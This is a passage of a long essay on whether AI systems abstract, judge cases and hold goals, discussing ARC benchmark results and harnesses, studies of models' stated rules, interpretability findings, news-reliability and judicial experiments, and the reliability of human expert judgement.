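The computer scientist François Chollet wanted a test that nobody could pass by means of long training. He argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with more data or write the solution into the program. He proposed to measure instead how efficiently a system acquires new skills from limited experience, a definition that Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, also use. Leaving out the weights that Chollet gave to different tasks and courses of training, his measure for one task is roughly:

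intelligence = GD / (P + E)

GD is the difficulty of generalising, meaning how far the solution goes beyond what the training examples supply. P is what the system knew about the task beforehand, and E is what it learned from practice. Suppose two systems start with P = 0.1 and reach the same skill on a task with GD = 0.6. If one needed E = 0.2 and the other E = 1.1, they score 2 and 0.5, a difference that comparing only their final skill would miss.

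Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defined them by the length of the shortest possible programs, which no algorithm can find in general. His practical substitute was a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. He kept P low by relying only on ideas that people have from very early in life, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and kept E low by giving only a few demonstrations.

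In one puzzle, each demonstration starts with a three-by-three grid that has one grey cell in every row, and ends with a grid in which a single colour fills each row. By comparing the demonstrations, the solver can work out that a row's colour depends on where its grey cell was (say, red for left, yellow for middle and green for right). The solver then has to colour a new grid correctly.

The demonstrations do not strictly determine this rule. Another researcher wrote a program to generate more examples of the puzzle, and it also allows wider grids. It divides each row into three regions and picks the colour by the region that contains the odd cell, which fits the demonstrations too. Beger, Yi and Mitchell asked AI models to write programs for ARC rules, and only about 3% of the programs passed when tested on broader versions of this kind. They reasonably do not count this against the models,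 since a person would have little reason to think of the broader rule either. But an ARC score therefore measures agreement with the rule the puzzle's designer had in mind, and a system could abstract correctly from the examples and still arrive at a different rule.

### From 54% to 99.9%

In the 2024 ARC competition, the best entry solved about 54% of the hidden puzzles. A preview version of OpenAI's model o3 then solved 76% of a different hidden set, and 88% with more computation (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*).

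In 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, released the harder ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the main advance was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a program for a puzzle, then revises it using feedback on how well it does. Networks of only 7 million parameters also became competitive, with no prior training on other data. In February 2026 Google reported that its Gemini 3 Deep Think system scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, and said that ARC Prize had verified the figure.

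Four large AI companies now publish their ARC scores, which gives them a reason to train for the test. Beger, Yi and Mitchell mention reports that o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Under Chollet's definition, this training counts as experience and should lower a model's measured intelligence. But an ARC score is only the percentage of puzzles solved, and outsiders cannot adjust it because they do not know how much prior knowledge and experience a commercial model has. High scores on the first two ARC tests are therefore weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense than they seem.

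ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, makes specific preparation harder. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes it as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The system has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan. In ARC Prize's launch paper, the best model scored 0.50%. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a verified score of 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two verified scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

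The difference lies in what the model could remember. A game takes many separate requests to the model, and the harness around the model determines what carries over from one to the next. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the earlier conversation when it grows too long.

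Memory mattered more than extra thinking. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's own measurements, published in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), show that Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first on the official harness.

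The 62.7% score is the one to use for comparing models, because ARC Prize can run any developer's model on the Standard harness. News reports that set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% compared scores from different harnesses, as TNW admits its own coverage did. I think 99.9% is better evidence of whether Astra can learn the games, because remembering its experience doesn't give Astra more of it. Credit for that score belongs to the model and its harness together, much as credit for AlphaGo's move 37 belongs to its networks and its search.

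ARC Prize also counted actions, and found that Astra used fewer than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This measures efficiency in Chollet's sense better than the percentage of games solved does, because each action gives the model a little more experience. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the result human parity. But counting actions leaves out what the model learned before the game started, which for a language model is an enormous amount. ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of the games as logical rules, in a shorthand it had devised. We would expect this from a system that abstracts, although the rules a model writes down may not be the ones it follows.

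### Right answers and unintended rules

Researchers can ask a model for its rule as well as its answer. Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues did this with ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles about sixteen concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had reported a large gap on these puzzles between people and GPT-4, then the leading model. By 2025 o3 had closed the gap, and Mitchell's group wanted to know how.

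Researchers gave 480 puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For each puzzle, the model had to return a finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fit the demonstrations in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit them. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of raters agreed 84.8% of the time on average. The researchers compared the models' answers with those that online participants had given in an earlier study.

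In one puzzle, the solver is shown several coloured shapes and has to remove the top and bottom ones, and a human participant described the rule in almost those words. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the demonstrations by coincidence but gave a wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude took the colour numbers that occurred least often and chose the second smallest, which happened to be right.

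These are the results when the models received the grids as text and could run Python code:

| | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended rule | Correct grids with a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

The last two columns are shares of the correct grids. The raters could not classify another 18.8% of the human rules, so the human figures might be somewhat higher. Even so, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that did not capture the abstraction the puzzle was testing, which is a good reason not to treat its accuracy as a measure of abstraction.

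Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When the models received pictures instead of text, o3's accuracy fell to 29.2%, but 40.0% of its rules captured the intended idea. It often gave the right rule but misread or misdrew the grid.

A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the model's answer grid matched its stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked. This is some evidence that the model used the rule, but a rule made up to suit the answer would match too. When they ran part of the experiment three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles, so a single stated rule is weak evidence of how a model interprets a puzzle.

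The comparison with people is also uneven, because the participants saw coloured pictures while the models in the table read digits that stood for colours. A person given the digits might also notice that the 7s were always larger than the 3s. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are questioning the inference from high scores to humanlike abstraction, and that the models earned those scores by reading the same digits.

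An unintended rule may also be quite abstract. In a puzzle about removing magenta objects outside a container, Gemini's rule removed any magenta cell next to an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues treat this as a stand-in for containment, but mathematicians define the outside of a closed curve in a similar way, and the rule would work for containers of any shape. It would fail if an object outside the container were a solid block three cells wide, because it would remove the outer cells and leave the middle one. Finding where a rule would fail is more useful than calling it unintended, which doesn't identify such cases.

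In a simpler experiment that does not require interpreting rules, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. The digits were arbitrary labels, so replacing them did not change the puzzles. On the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. This was a preliminary test of one model, but it strongly suggests that some of the model's success depended on the digits. On ARC-AGI-1 the model still solved about four-fifths as many puzzles with the symbols, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

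### The same rule used in five ways

Mitchell's group came closest to repeating the study with 2026 models in *PotARCin*, which has a different design. A person who has grasped a rule can usually do more with it than finish one grid. So Beger and colleagues asked five models to write a program for each rule, to say which of five finished examples followed it, to make up a new example, to repair a faulty one, and to work backwards from an output to a possible input. They used 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 50 new ones of their own:

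| | Old puzzles: grid correct | Old puzzles: all five uses correct | New puzzles: grid correct | New puzzles: all five uses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five uses of a puzzle. GPT-5.4's success rates on the individual uses of the old puzzles ranged from 73.6% to 85.1%. If its successes had been independent, it would have passed all five on only 34.0% of puzzles. It did better because some puzzles are easier than others across all five uses. The new puzzles are probably also harder than the old ones, so the low scores on them don't measure how much having seen the old ones helped the models.

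Beger and colleagues also found that when a model had written a correct program but got another question wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time. They take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly, but we should expect a low figure anyway, because a program that captures the rule will disagree with a wrong answer. A more informative measure is how often a model went wrong despite having written a correct program. On the old puzzles, GPT-5.4 did so in 113 of 639 attempts to make up an example and in 90 of 3,185 verdicts on finished examples.

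These errors may be slips. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five uses. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when asked for five different uses, and in 20.2% when asked for the same use five times. So most of the failures would have appeared without any change of question, which suggests unreliability more than a missing concept. People also make slips, and no human participants attempted the five uses for comparison.

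In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found the same unreliability when the question stayed the same. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the ConceptARC concepts, with ten test grids for each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tested, solved at least one test grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. It solved 83% of the grids for "centre", but only 33% for "count" and 36% for "same and different". One wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong, so some of these failures may also be slips, but slips alone don't obviously explain why the model did so much worse at comparing shapes than at finding a centre.

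Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. It solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles when given three demonstrations of each, and for 58.3% when given 24. The second score was higher than any of the language models', but Chollet's measure counts the extra demonstrations against the network.

### Memorising and generalising inside one network

Behavioural tests don't show what happens inside a network between the examples and the answer. The clearest case in which researchers have found out is still the small network that adds numbers as if moving around a clock with 113 hours. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out this method in 2023 and also tracked how the network learned it during training.

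The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. After thousands more rounds of training, its performance on the other sums improved abruptly. Someone who saw only the test scores might have thought the network had suddenly understood addition.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network developed the circular method gradually. At each stage of training, they tested the network with only the parts of its calculation that used the circles, and also with those parts removed. The circular method was already developing while scores on new sums were poor, but the memorised answers still outweighed it in the network's output. The training procedure penalised large weights, which favoured the circular method because it needed less weight than a long list of answers. Scores jumped when the memorised answers faded.

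A network may be developing a general method alongside its memorised answers without its scores showing it. Finding that a model uses a shortcut therefore does not show that it has no general method. This weakens the objection that language models rely on memorised text and shortcuts, which Goldstein and Levinstein list as one of the main challenges to the idea that these models represent the world.

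### Roles, operations and values

In 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues looked for general methods in large language models. They used sequences of made-up words in which the third word repeats the first, such as "dax wug dax", or the second, such as "dax wug wug". The model sees a few examples of one pattern and then has to finish a new sequence with different words. It cannot answer from memory, because the words are new.

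Yang and colleagues traced the model's answers to three groups of attention heads, the components that move information from one place in the text to another. Heads in the early layers replace each word with its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers use the roles in the earlier examples to work out which role comes next. Heads in the late layers find and output the word that fills that role. When they copied the activity of the early heads from a text with one pattern into a text with the other, the model's prediction tended to shift to the word that the first pattern required, which shows that the roles helped to cause the answer.

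Berkeley argued that a geometer's proof about one triangle holds for every triangle because it uses nothing peculiar to the one on the page. Similarly, the middle heads use nothing peculiar to "dax", so any word can fill the same role. This is the best evidence so far that language models contain something like the variables of algebra. The patterns were very simple, though, so the result does not show that the same heads solve ARC puzzles.

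Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal activity of models reading ARC-style puzzles. For Qwen3.5-27B, they recorded activity just after the demonstrations and measured how often it was more similar for two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than for two with different operations. Chance would give 50%. In a middle layer the figure was 73.4%, and it fell only to 71.6% when they compared puzzles that looked alike. Grouping by the sixteen concepts was weaker, at 64.5%. The model's activity seems to reflect what happens to the objects more than the spatial concept used to select them. But the researchers note that they have not shown that the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

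Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence about a less geometrical sort of abstraction. In *BACH-V*, they trained probes on general descriptions of ten values, including curiosity and courage, in six small language models. The probes then also picked out the right value in stories about particular events. In one such story, children spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic, and the word "curiosity" never appears. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the activity that a probe had picked out, the models' judgements about events and their choices between actions shifted, but their reading of the general descriptions did not. GPT-4o wrote much of the material and labelled the training text, so the match may partly reflect one model's style. Still, the general idea and the particular case seem to share a representation, as one would expect from Buckner's account.

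### Orbits without gravity

Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a failure in 2025. They trained a network of the same type as a language model on simulated planets moving around stars, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton explained such orbits with a law that gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

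If the network had been relying on something like this law, it should have needed little extra training to predict the force on a planet. Vafa and colleagues gave it that training, and its predictions were poor. They then used a program to search for the formula that best described the predicted forces in each of several samples of solar systems. The formulas did not resemble Newton's, and they differed from sample to sample. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb for particular situations instead of a law.

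Predicting a planet's position does not require a concept of force. Decades before Newton, Johannes Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which were also an abstraction. The network may have found similar regularities, which a test for Newton's law would miss. But that would not explain why the formulas changed from sample to sample, since a single rule for how planets accelerate can be derived from Kepler's laws alone.

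One explanation can account for both the adding network and the orbit network. A general method for addition needed smaller weights than memorised answers did, and the training rewarded smaller weights. Rules of thumb predicted a planet's next position well enough, so nothing pushed the orbit network to learn a single law. On this explanation, networks abstract when abstraction is the easiest way to do well in training, and researchers would have to check how often that happens for each kind of task.

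### An experiment that would divide the two sides

People who think AI systems abstract cite Yang's roles, the circles in the adding network and how quickly Astra learned new games. They see the unintended rules as mistakes by a system that usually finds the intended one. Sceptics cite GPT-5.2's trouble with symbols, the puzzles that a model solves once but not ten times, and the orbits. They think the successes come from a large stock of narrow rules that will fail on cases unlike those in training. A score of 80% is consistent with both views.

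To tell whether a model is using the intended rule or a shortcut, researchers would need puzzles for which the rule and the most likely shortcuts give different answers. Mondorf and colleagues' program can already generate thousands of puzzles about a chosen concept. Researchers could adapt it so that, for example, the odd shape always has the highest-numbered colour in the demonstrations and the lowest in the test. Models and people would both attempt the puzzles in digits, in symbols and as pictures, which would fill the gap in the 2025 study.

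The researchers would then change the model's internal activity, as Yang and colleagues did, for example from the state that goes with recolouring to the state that goes with removing. If the model has a general idea of removal, it should then remove the right objects from grids of every layout, including kinds it has never seen. If it has a set of narrow rules instead, the change should work for some layouts and produce nonsense in others. The result could easily differ between "centre" and "same and different", in which case each side would be right about some concepts.

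The insurer could try a small version of this on its own system with two invented claims. In the first, a round bottle of water on the windowsill burnt the desk by focusing sunlight, as crystal does. In the second, the crystal bowl stood in a room that gets no sun. A system that had learned how the damage happens should accept the first claim and question the second, while one that had learned to associate crystal with paid claims would do the opposite.

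## Whether matching human verdicts shows judgement

An insurer that wanted to know whether its system judges well would probably start by counting how often the system's verdicts matched those of its senior claims handlers. What a high count shows depends on how the system reached its verdicts and how good the handlers' verdicts were.

### Six models and 2,286 news outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six language models whether news outlets were reliable. Each model read the text of every outlet's homepage and labelled the outlet "reliable" or "unreliable", without being given a definition of either word. The researchers compared the labels with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff check, for example, whether an outlet corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

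The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of those, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The models were more likely to reject a reliable outlet if it leaned right. Loru and colleagues suspect that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, and that models therefore mark down reliable outlets that use some of the same words. An insurer's system would make a similar mistake if it refused honest claims from a postcode with a lot of fraud.

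A second organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, also has a middle category. The models often matched more than 90% of its ratings at the extremes. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the middling outlets unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. Skill in judging shows mostly in borderline cases, so the agreement at the extremes is less informative.

The researchers then withheld the homepages and gave the models only each outlet's web address. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Loru and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may be recalling associations from training rather than evaluating the homepages. That suspicion is reasonable, but a well-informed person could also rate a famous newspaper from its name, and its reputation is better evidence of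 whether it corrects mistakes than one day's headlines are. More worryingly, the models may have read the ratings themselves during training, in which case the agreement shows memory. Testing the models on invented outlets, which have no reputation, would help to separate these explanations.

Each model also listed keywords that supposedly lay behind its verdicts, such as "local news" for reliable outlets and "deep state" for unreliable ones. Loru and colleagues infer the models' rules of thumb from these lists, but the listed keywords may not be what determined the verdicts. Newer models have also replaced all six, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash were small, cheap versions even when new.

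### Fifty volunteers in Rome

To compare procedures as well as verdicts, Loru and colleagues recruited fifty people with no training in checking sources. Each volunteer picked five of six criteria and ranked them by importance, then browsed six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, and said whether the site was reliable. AI agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash went through the same steps. Some sites blocked the agents, so the comparison covers only 27 outlets.

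The agents rejected every outlet that NewsGuard considered unreliable, along with many that it considered reliable. The volunteers' verdicts had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. Both groups put factual accuracy first among the criteria. After that, the agents favoured openness about ownership, which the volunteers often ranked last. The volunteers gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

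Loru and colleagues conclude that the two groups agreed about accuracy for different reasons. They say the volunteers probably reasoned about the content, whereas the agents followed patterns of words learned in training. But the experiment could not show this, because it recorded the same choice from both groups and did not examine how either group made it. The volunteers had 15 to 20 minutes for the whole session, or about three minutes a site, and the researchers themselves note that people in such conditions often go by surface cues. If anything, the agents' criteria were closer than the volunteers' to those of professional fact-checkers.

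The paper warns of "epistemia", defined as "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification". Walter Quattrociocchi, one of its authors, put the underlying claim more bluntly in Scientific American: "Where a human judges, a model correlates." This may be true of the six models, but the agreement rates and keyword lists don't establish it. They show that the models' mistakes, like people's, follow a pattern.

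### Seven fault lines

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make a more general case, dividing human judging into seven stages and claiming that language models do something different at each. They also hold that epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate, because the user receives a finished answer that no one has evaluated. No score could refute this claim, because it depends on whether the model evaluates anything, and the seven differences are meant to show that it does not.

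A difference between two ways of reaching a verdict matters here only if judging requires one of them. The last column of this table gives the result of asking, for each difference, whether someone could be on the models' side of it and still judge well:

| Fault line | The claimed difference | Does judging require the human side? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | People start from what they see, hear and sense in others; models start from text | No |
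| Parsing | People take in a situation; models cut text into pieces | No |
| Experience | People use memories of events and an early grasp of objects and minds; models use associations between words | Not in this form |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals guide people; models have none | Only for responsible thought |
| Causality | People reason about causes; models follow correlations | Yes, where the verdict depends on a cause |
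| Metacognition | People notice their doubts and can withhold a verdict; models must always answer | Yes |
| Value | People's verdicts express what they care about and have consequences for them; models' verdicts do neither | Only for responsible thought |

Grounding describes how people usually learn the facts of a case. But an appeal judge works mainly from a written record, and we still count her decision as a judgement even though she didn't witness the events.

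The point about parsing compares an early stage of processing in a model with a later stage in a person. Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that a model may receive "therapist" as "the rapist", and they contrast this with a person who has already recognised people, intentions and threats. But splitting up text is a language model's first step, comparable to light reaching a person's eye. Judging depends on what the later layers do with that input, and in Othello-GPT they used it to build a representation of the board.

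A claims handler with amnesia might remember no claim from her career and still recognise accidental damage, but she would need to know how heat and glass behave. Whether a system can learn this from text is a question about its knowledge, not about whether it has a past, and tests can address it.

Requiring motivation and value means returning to Smith's standard of responsible thought. They matter less for skill in applying concepts to cases, and many people hope that a judge's emotions will have little influence on her verdicts.

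Skill at judging does depend on understanding causes. A handler who cannot tell what burnt the desk can only guess whether the damage was accidental. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite experiments in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships. That is good evidence of a weakness, but it does not support their conclusion that models build no causal explanations at all. They also describe a model's output as a walk through a graph of words, in which nothing separates true continuations from false ones. This describes only how the software picks each word, not how the network arrives at the probabilities.

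The metacognitive fault line is the most relevant to judging, because part of judging well is knowing when the evidence does not settle a case. A model can decline to give a verdict even though it must always produce a next word, since the next words can be "I can't tell without a photograph". Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such sentences are only text and do not reflect an internal signal of doubt. One test is whether a model's confidence rises and falls with its accuracy. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that it did for large models on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. When a model gave answers a probability of 70%, roughly 70% of them were right. Models have this ability, but it is patchy, and they still state falsehoods confidently.

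### A war crimes appeal

Courts are a better place than news ratings to look for the difference between following a rule and judging a case. One American appeal judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, though the court decided the case on other grounds. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for such work, and that a persuasive legal answer does not prove that a principled process produced it.

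A 2016 experiment makes a direct comparison possible. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges one of four versions of an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The versions varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted the precedent. A judge who only applied the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character. In the experiment, the defendant's character affected the judges' decisions, while the precedent had no detectable effect.

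Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, put the same appeal to GPT-4o. It followed the precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but set them aside as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote for them and they lightly edited.

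The same pattern appeared in a later experiment on which state's law should govern a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

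His question suggests an argument that GPT-4o lacks something experience teaches, because it resembles the students, and experienced judges are better at judging than students are. But the judges may have learned from experience when a strict reading of the law would be unjust, or they may have grown used to deciding by whom they like. The experiment does not show which, because a defendant's charm has no obvious bearing on whether he committed a war crime. It was also small, with 31 judges, or fewer than eight per version on average. Each judge saw only one version, so nobody knows which of them would have ruled differently on another.

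According to the summary, formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. A more plausible explanation, from Posner's lecture, is that models learn from judicial opinions, which give the "official story" in which only the law counts. A model trained on them would learn that judges do not mention sympathy. Other evidence suggests that the habit is not fixed. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2026) had models estimate how ordinary people judge what is reasonable, in nearly 10,000 simulated decisions based on three published studies. The models reproduced patterns that depart from legal doctrine. When judging negligence, for example, they gave more weight to what most people do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost. So models can imitate both informal and formal judging, which makes agreement with either harder to interpret.

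### Formulas that beat experts

If we measure an AI system's judgement by its agreement with people, it matters how well people judge. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting, for example, which prisoners would break parole and which students would do well. A typical formula added up a few facts, each with a fixed weight. In almost every study, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

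Later reviews supported him. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies in 2000 and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%, with similar accuracy in the rest. In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that predictions of job performance correlated 0.28 with later performance when experts combined the information about a candidate in their heads, compared with 0.44 when a formula combined it.

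Nobody thinks a weighted sum of facts exercises judgement in Smith's sense, so a system can be more accurate than a good judge of cases without being one. But Meehl's result is about combining facts, and someone has to supply those facts to a formula, just as they do to a rule-based program.

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg reported on twenty-nine psychologists who had tried to tell from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's own verdicts, and most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they were based on, probably because each formula kept the psychologist's general policy and left out the lapses.

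The same thing can inflate agreement scores. Suppose that on every claim there is a verdict most handlers would give, and that each handler gives it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two handlers then agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

If two claims handlers independently decide whether damage was accidental, and each has a 0.9 probability of giving the usual verdict on any claim, they agree with each other on 82% of claims. A system that always gives the usual verdict agrees with each handler on 90%. It can therefore match people more often than they match each other without understanding accidental damage any better than they do. It will also be wrong every time the usual verdict is wrong.

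### How much judges disagree

Real disagreements can be larger than this. In a 1981 study, 208 US federal judges sentenced the defendants in sixteen hypothetical cases. The average prison term was seven years, and two judges who read the same case differed by 3.8 years on average, as Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recount in their book *Noise* (2021). They also describe an insurance company that gave the same claims to several of its adjusters. The typical gap between two adjusters' figures was 43% of their average. Executives who were asked what gap they would expect between such professionals usually guessed about 10%.

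Some disagreement between judges is honest. One judge may think prison deters crime and another may doubt it, and each can apply her view consistently. A verdict that depends on how the case was presented is harder to defend. Wills, a psychologist, builds on research in which legal professionals, including judges, assessed criminal cases differently depending on the order of the evidence and whether they had given an interim opinion.

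A person can judge a claim well and still get it wrong. An insurance handler may weigh the letter, the photographs and the wording of the policy, yet be deceived by a skilful forger and pay a false claim. A colleague who rejects every claim on a Friday may get the same one right without judging it. Accuracy over many claims is still good evidence of skill, because luck is unlikely to last and forgers are rare. But a total score alone cannot distinguish a handler who understands the policy from a formula that happens to suit typical claims.

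Meehl described a kind of case that can show judgement. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't take injuries into account, so its prediction stays the same, while any sensible person would change theirs. Meehl also warned that experts see such exceptions too often and overrule good formulas, so a skilled judge has to recognise the real exceptions and follow the formula in other cases.

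### When a rule and its purpose conflict

Legal rules provide many such exceptions, because a rule's wording can fail to serve its purpose. Suppose the insurer requires owners to report damage within thirty days, so that an assessor can inspect it before anyone has altered it. A test could use claims in which the wording, the purpose and sympathy for the owner pull in different directions:

| Claim | Verdict by wording | Verdict by sympathy | Verdict by purpose |
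|---|---|---|---|
| A rude owner reports the burnt desk on day 45, but the insurer's assessor, visiting about a leak, photographed it on day 2 | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| A recent widow reports it on day 45, after sanding the desk smooth | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| A recent widow reports it on day 10, after sanding the desk smooth | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

The war crimes experiment varied sympathy and precedent but not purpose, so it could not show whether the judges departed from the law for a good reason. In this test, the three policies produce different patterns.

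The verdicts in the right-hand column are open to dispute. The widow in the third claim did everything the policy required, and a fair handler might pay because people are entitled to rely on the wording. Some lawyers think judges should nearly always follow the text. But a handler who follows it can still notice that the rule has failed to serve its purpose and send the file to a supervisor, and a system could do the same. The best evidence of judgement would therefore be that a system recognises the conflict, treats similar conflicts alike, and does not change its verdict when the owner's manners change.

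Researchers would need to invent the rules so that a model could not recall how a court had settled the matter. They would also need experienced claims handlers to decide the same claims. The claims should include relevant facts that nobody designing a formula would have listed. For example, an owner might report the desk on day 31, a day late, because the insurer's website and telephone line were down on day 30. A system that had only learned to weigh days, photographs and sanding would reject her claim. One success might be a coincidence or a memory of a similar case. But if a system correctly handled a hundred unrelated surprises like this, and ignored a hundred irrelevant ones, it would be hard to describe it as merely matching the handlers' verdicts.

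## Whether AI systems have goals of their own and act on the reasons they give

A system that handled all those surprises correctly would have shown that it can judge, but not yet that it decides in the full sense, which means forming an intention for reasons. To do that, it needs at least one goal that lasts long enough to explain several of its actions, and it must act on the reasons it gives. If the insurer's agent writes that it paid for the desk because the damage was sudden, the suddenness must have led it to pay.

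### The problem of instability

Suppose the agent pays a claim when its instructions begin "Settle this claim fairly" and refuses the same claim when they begin "Please reach a fair settlement". It would be odd to explain the payment by a wish to be fair, since that wish would have given the agent the same reason to pay both times.

Murray Shanahan and others have noticed that language models often react to small changes in wording. Goldstein and Levinstein think this sensitivity may be the most serious threat to the idea that the models have beliefs and desires. Interpretationists look for a range of actions that all serve one end, and they will not find it if the actions change with the phrasing. Representationalists have a similar problem, because an internal state that guides behaviour under one wording but not another hardly plays the role of a belief.

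Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. One is that each session with a model produces a different agent. The agent that plays chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poem the same model wrote on Monday, but it wants to win, and it plays well enough for that to be the best explanation of its moves. This is close to the role-play view, except that here the goals are real. But if every new wording creates a new agent, no change in behaviour could count against the claim that the model has goals. This reply therefore needs a test within a single session, such as whether the agent keeps to its aim when circumstances change partway through.

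The other reply is that one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different behaviour. A waiter who praises the fish at one table and the lamb at the next may want the same thing from both. On this view, the model's answers vary because it does not always say what it believes. But a vague enough goal can fit any behaviour, so a defender has to say in advance what would please the user. In the example, the insurer wanted a fair settlement both times, so a wish to please the insurer cannot explain why only one wording led to payment.

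### Utilities fitted to choices

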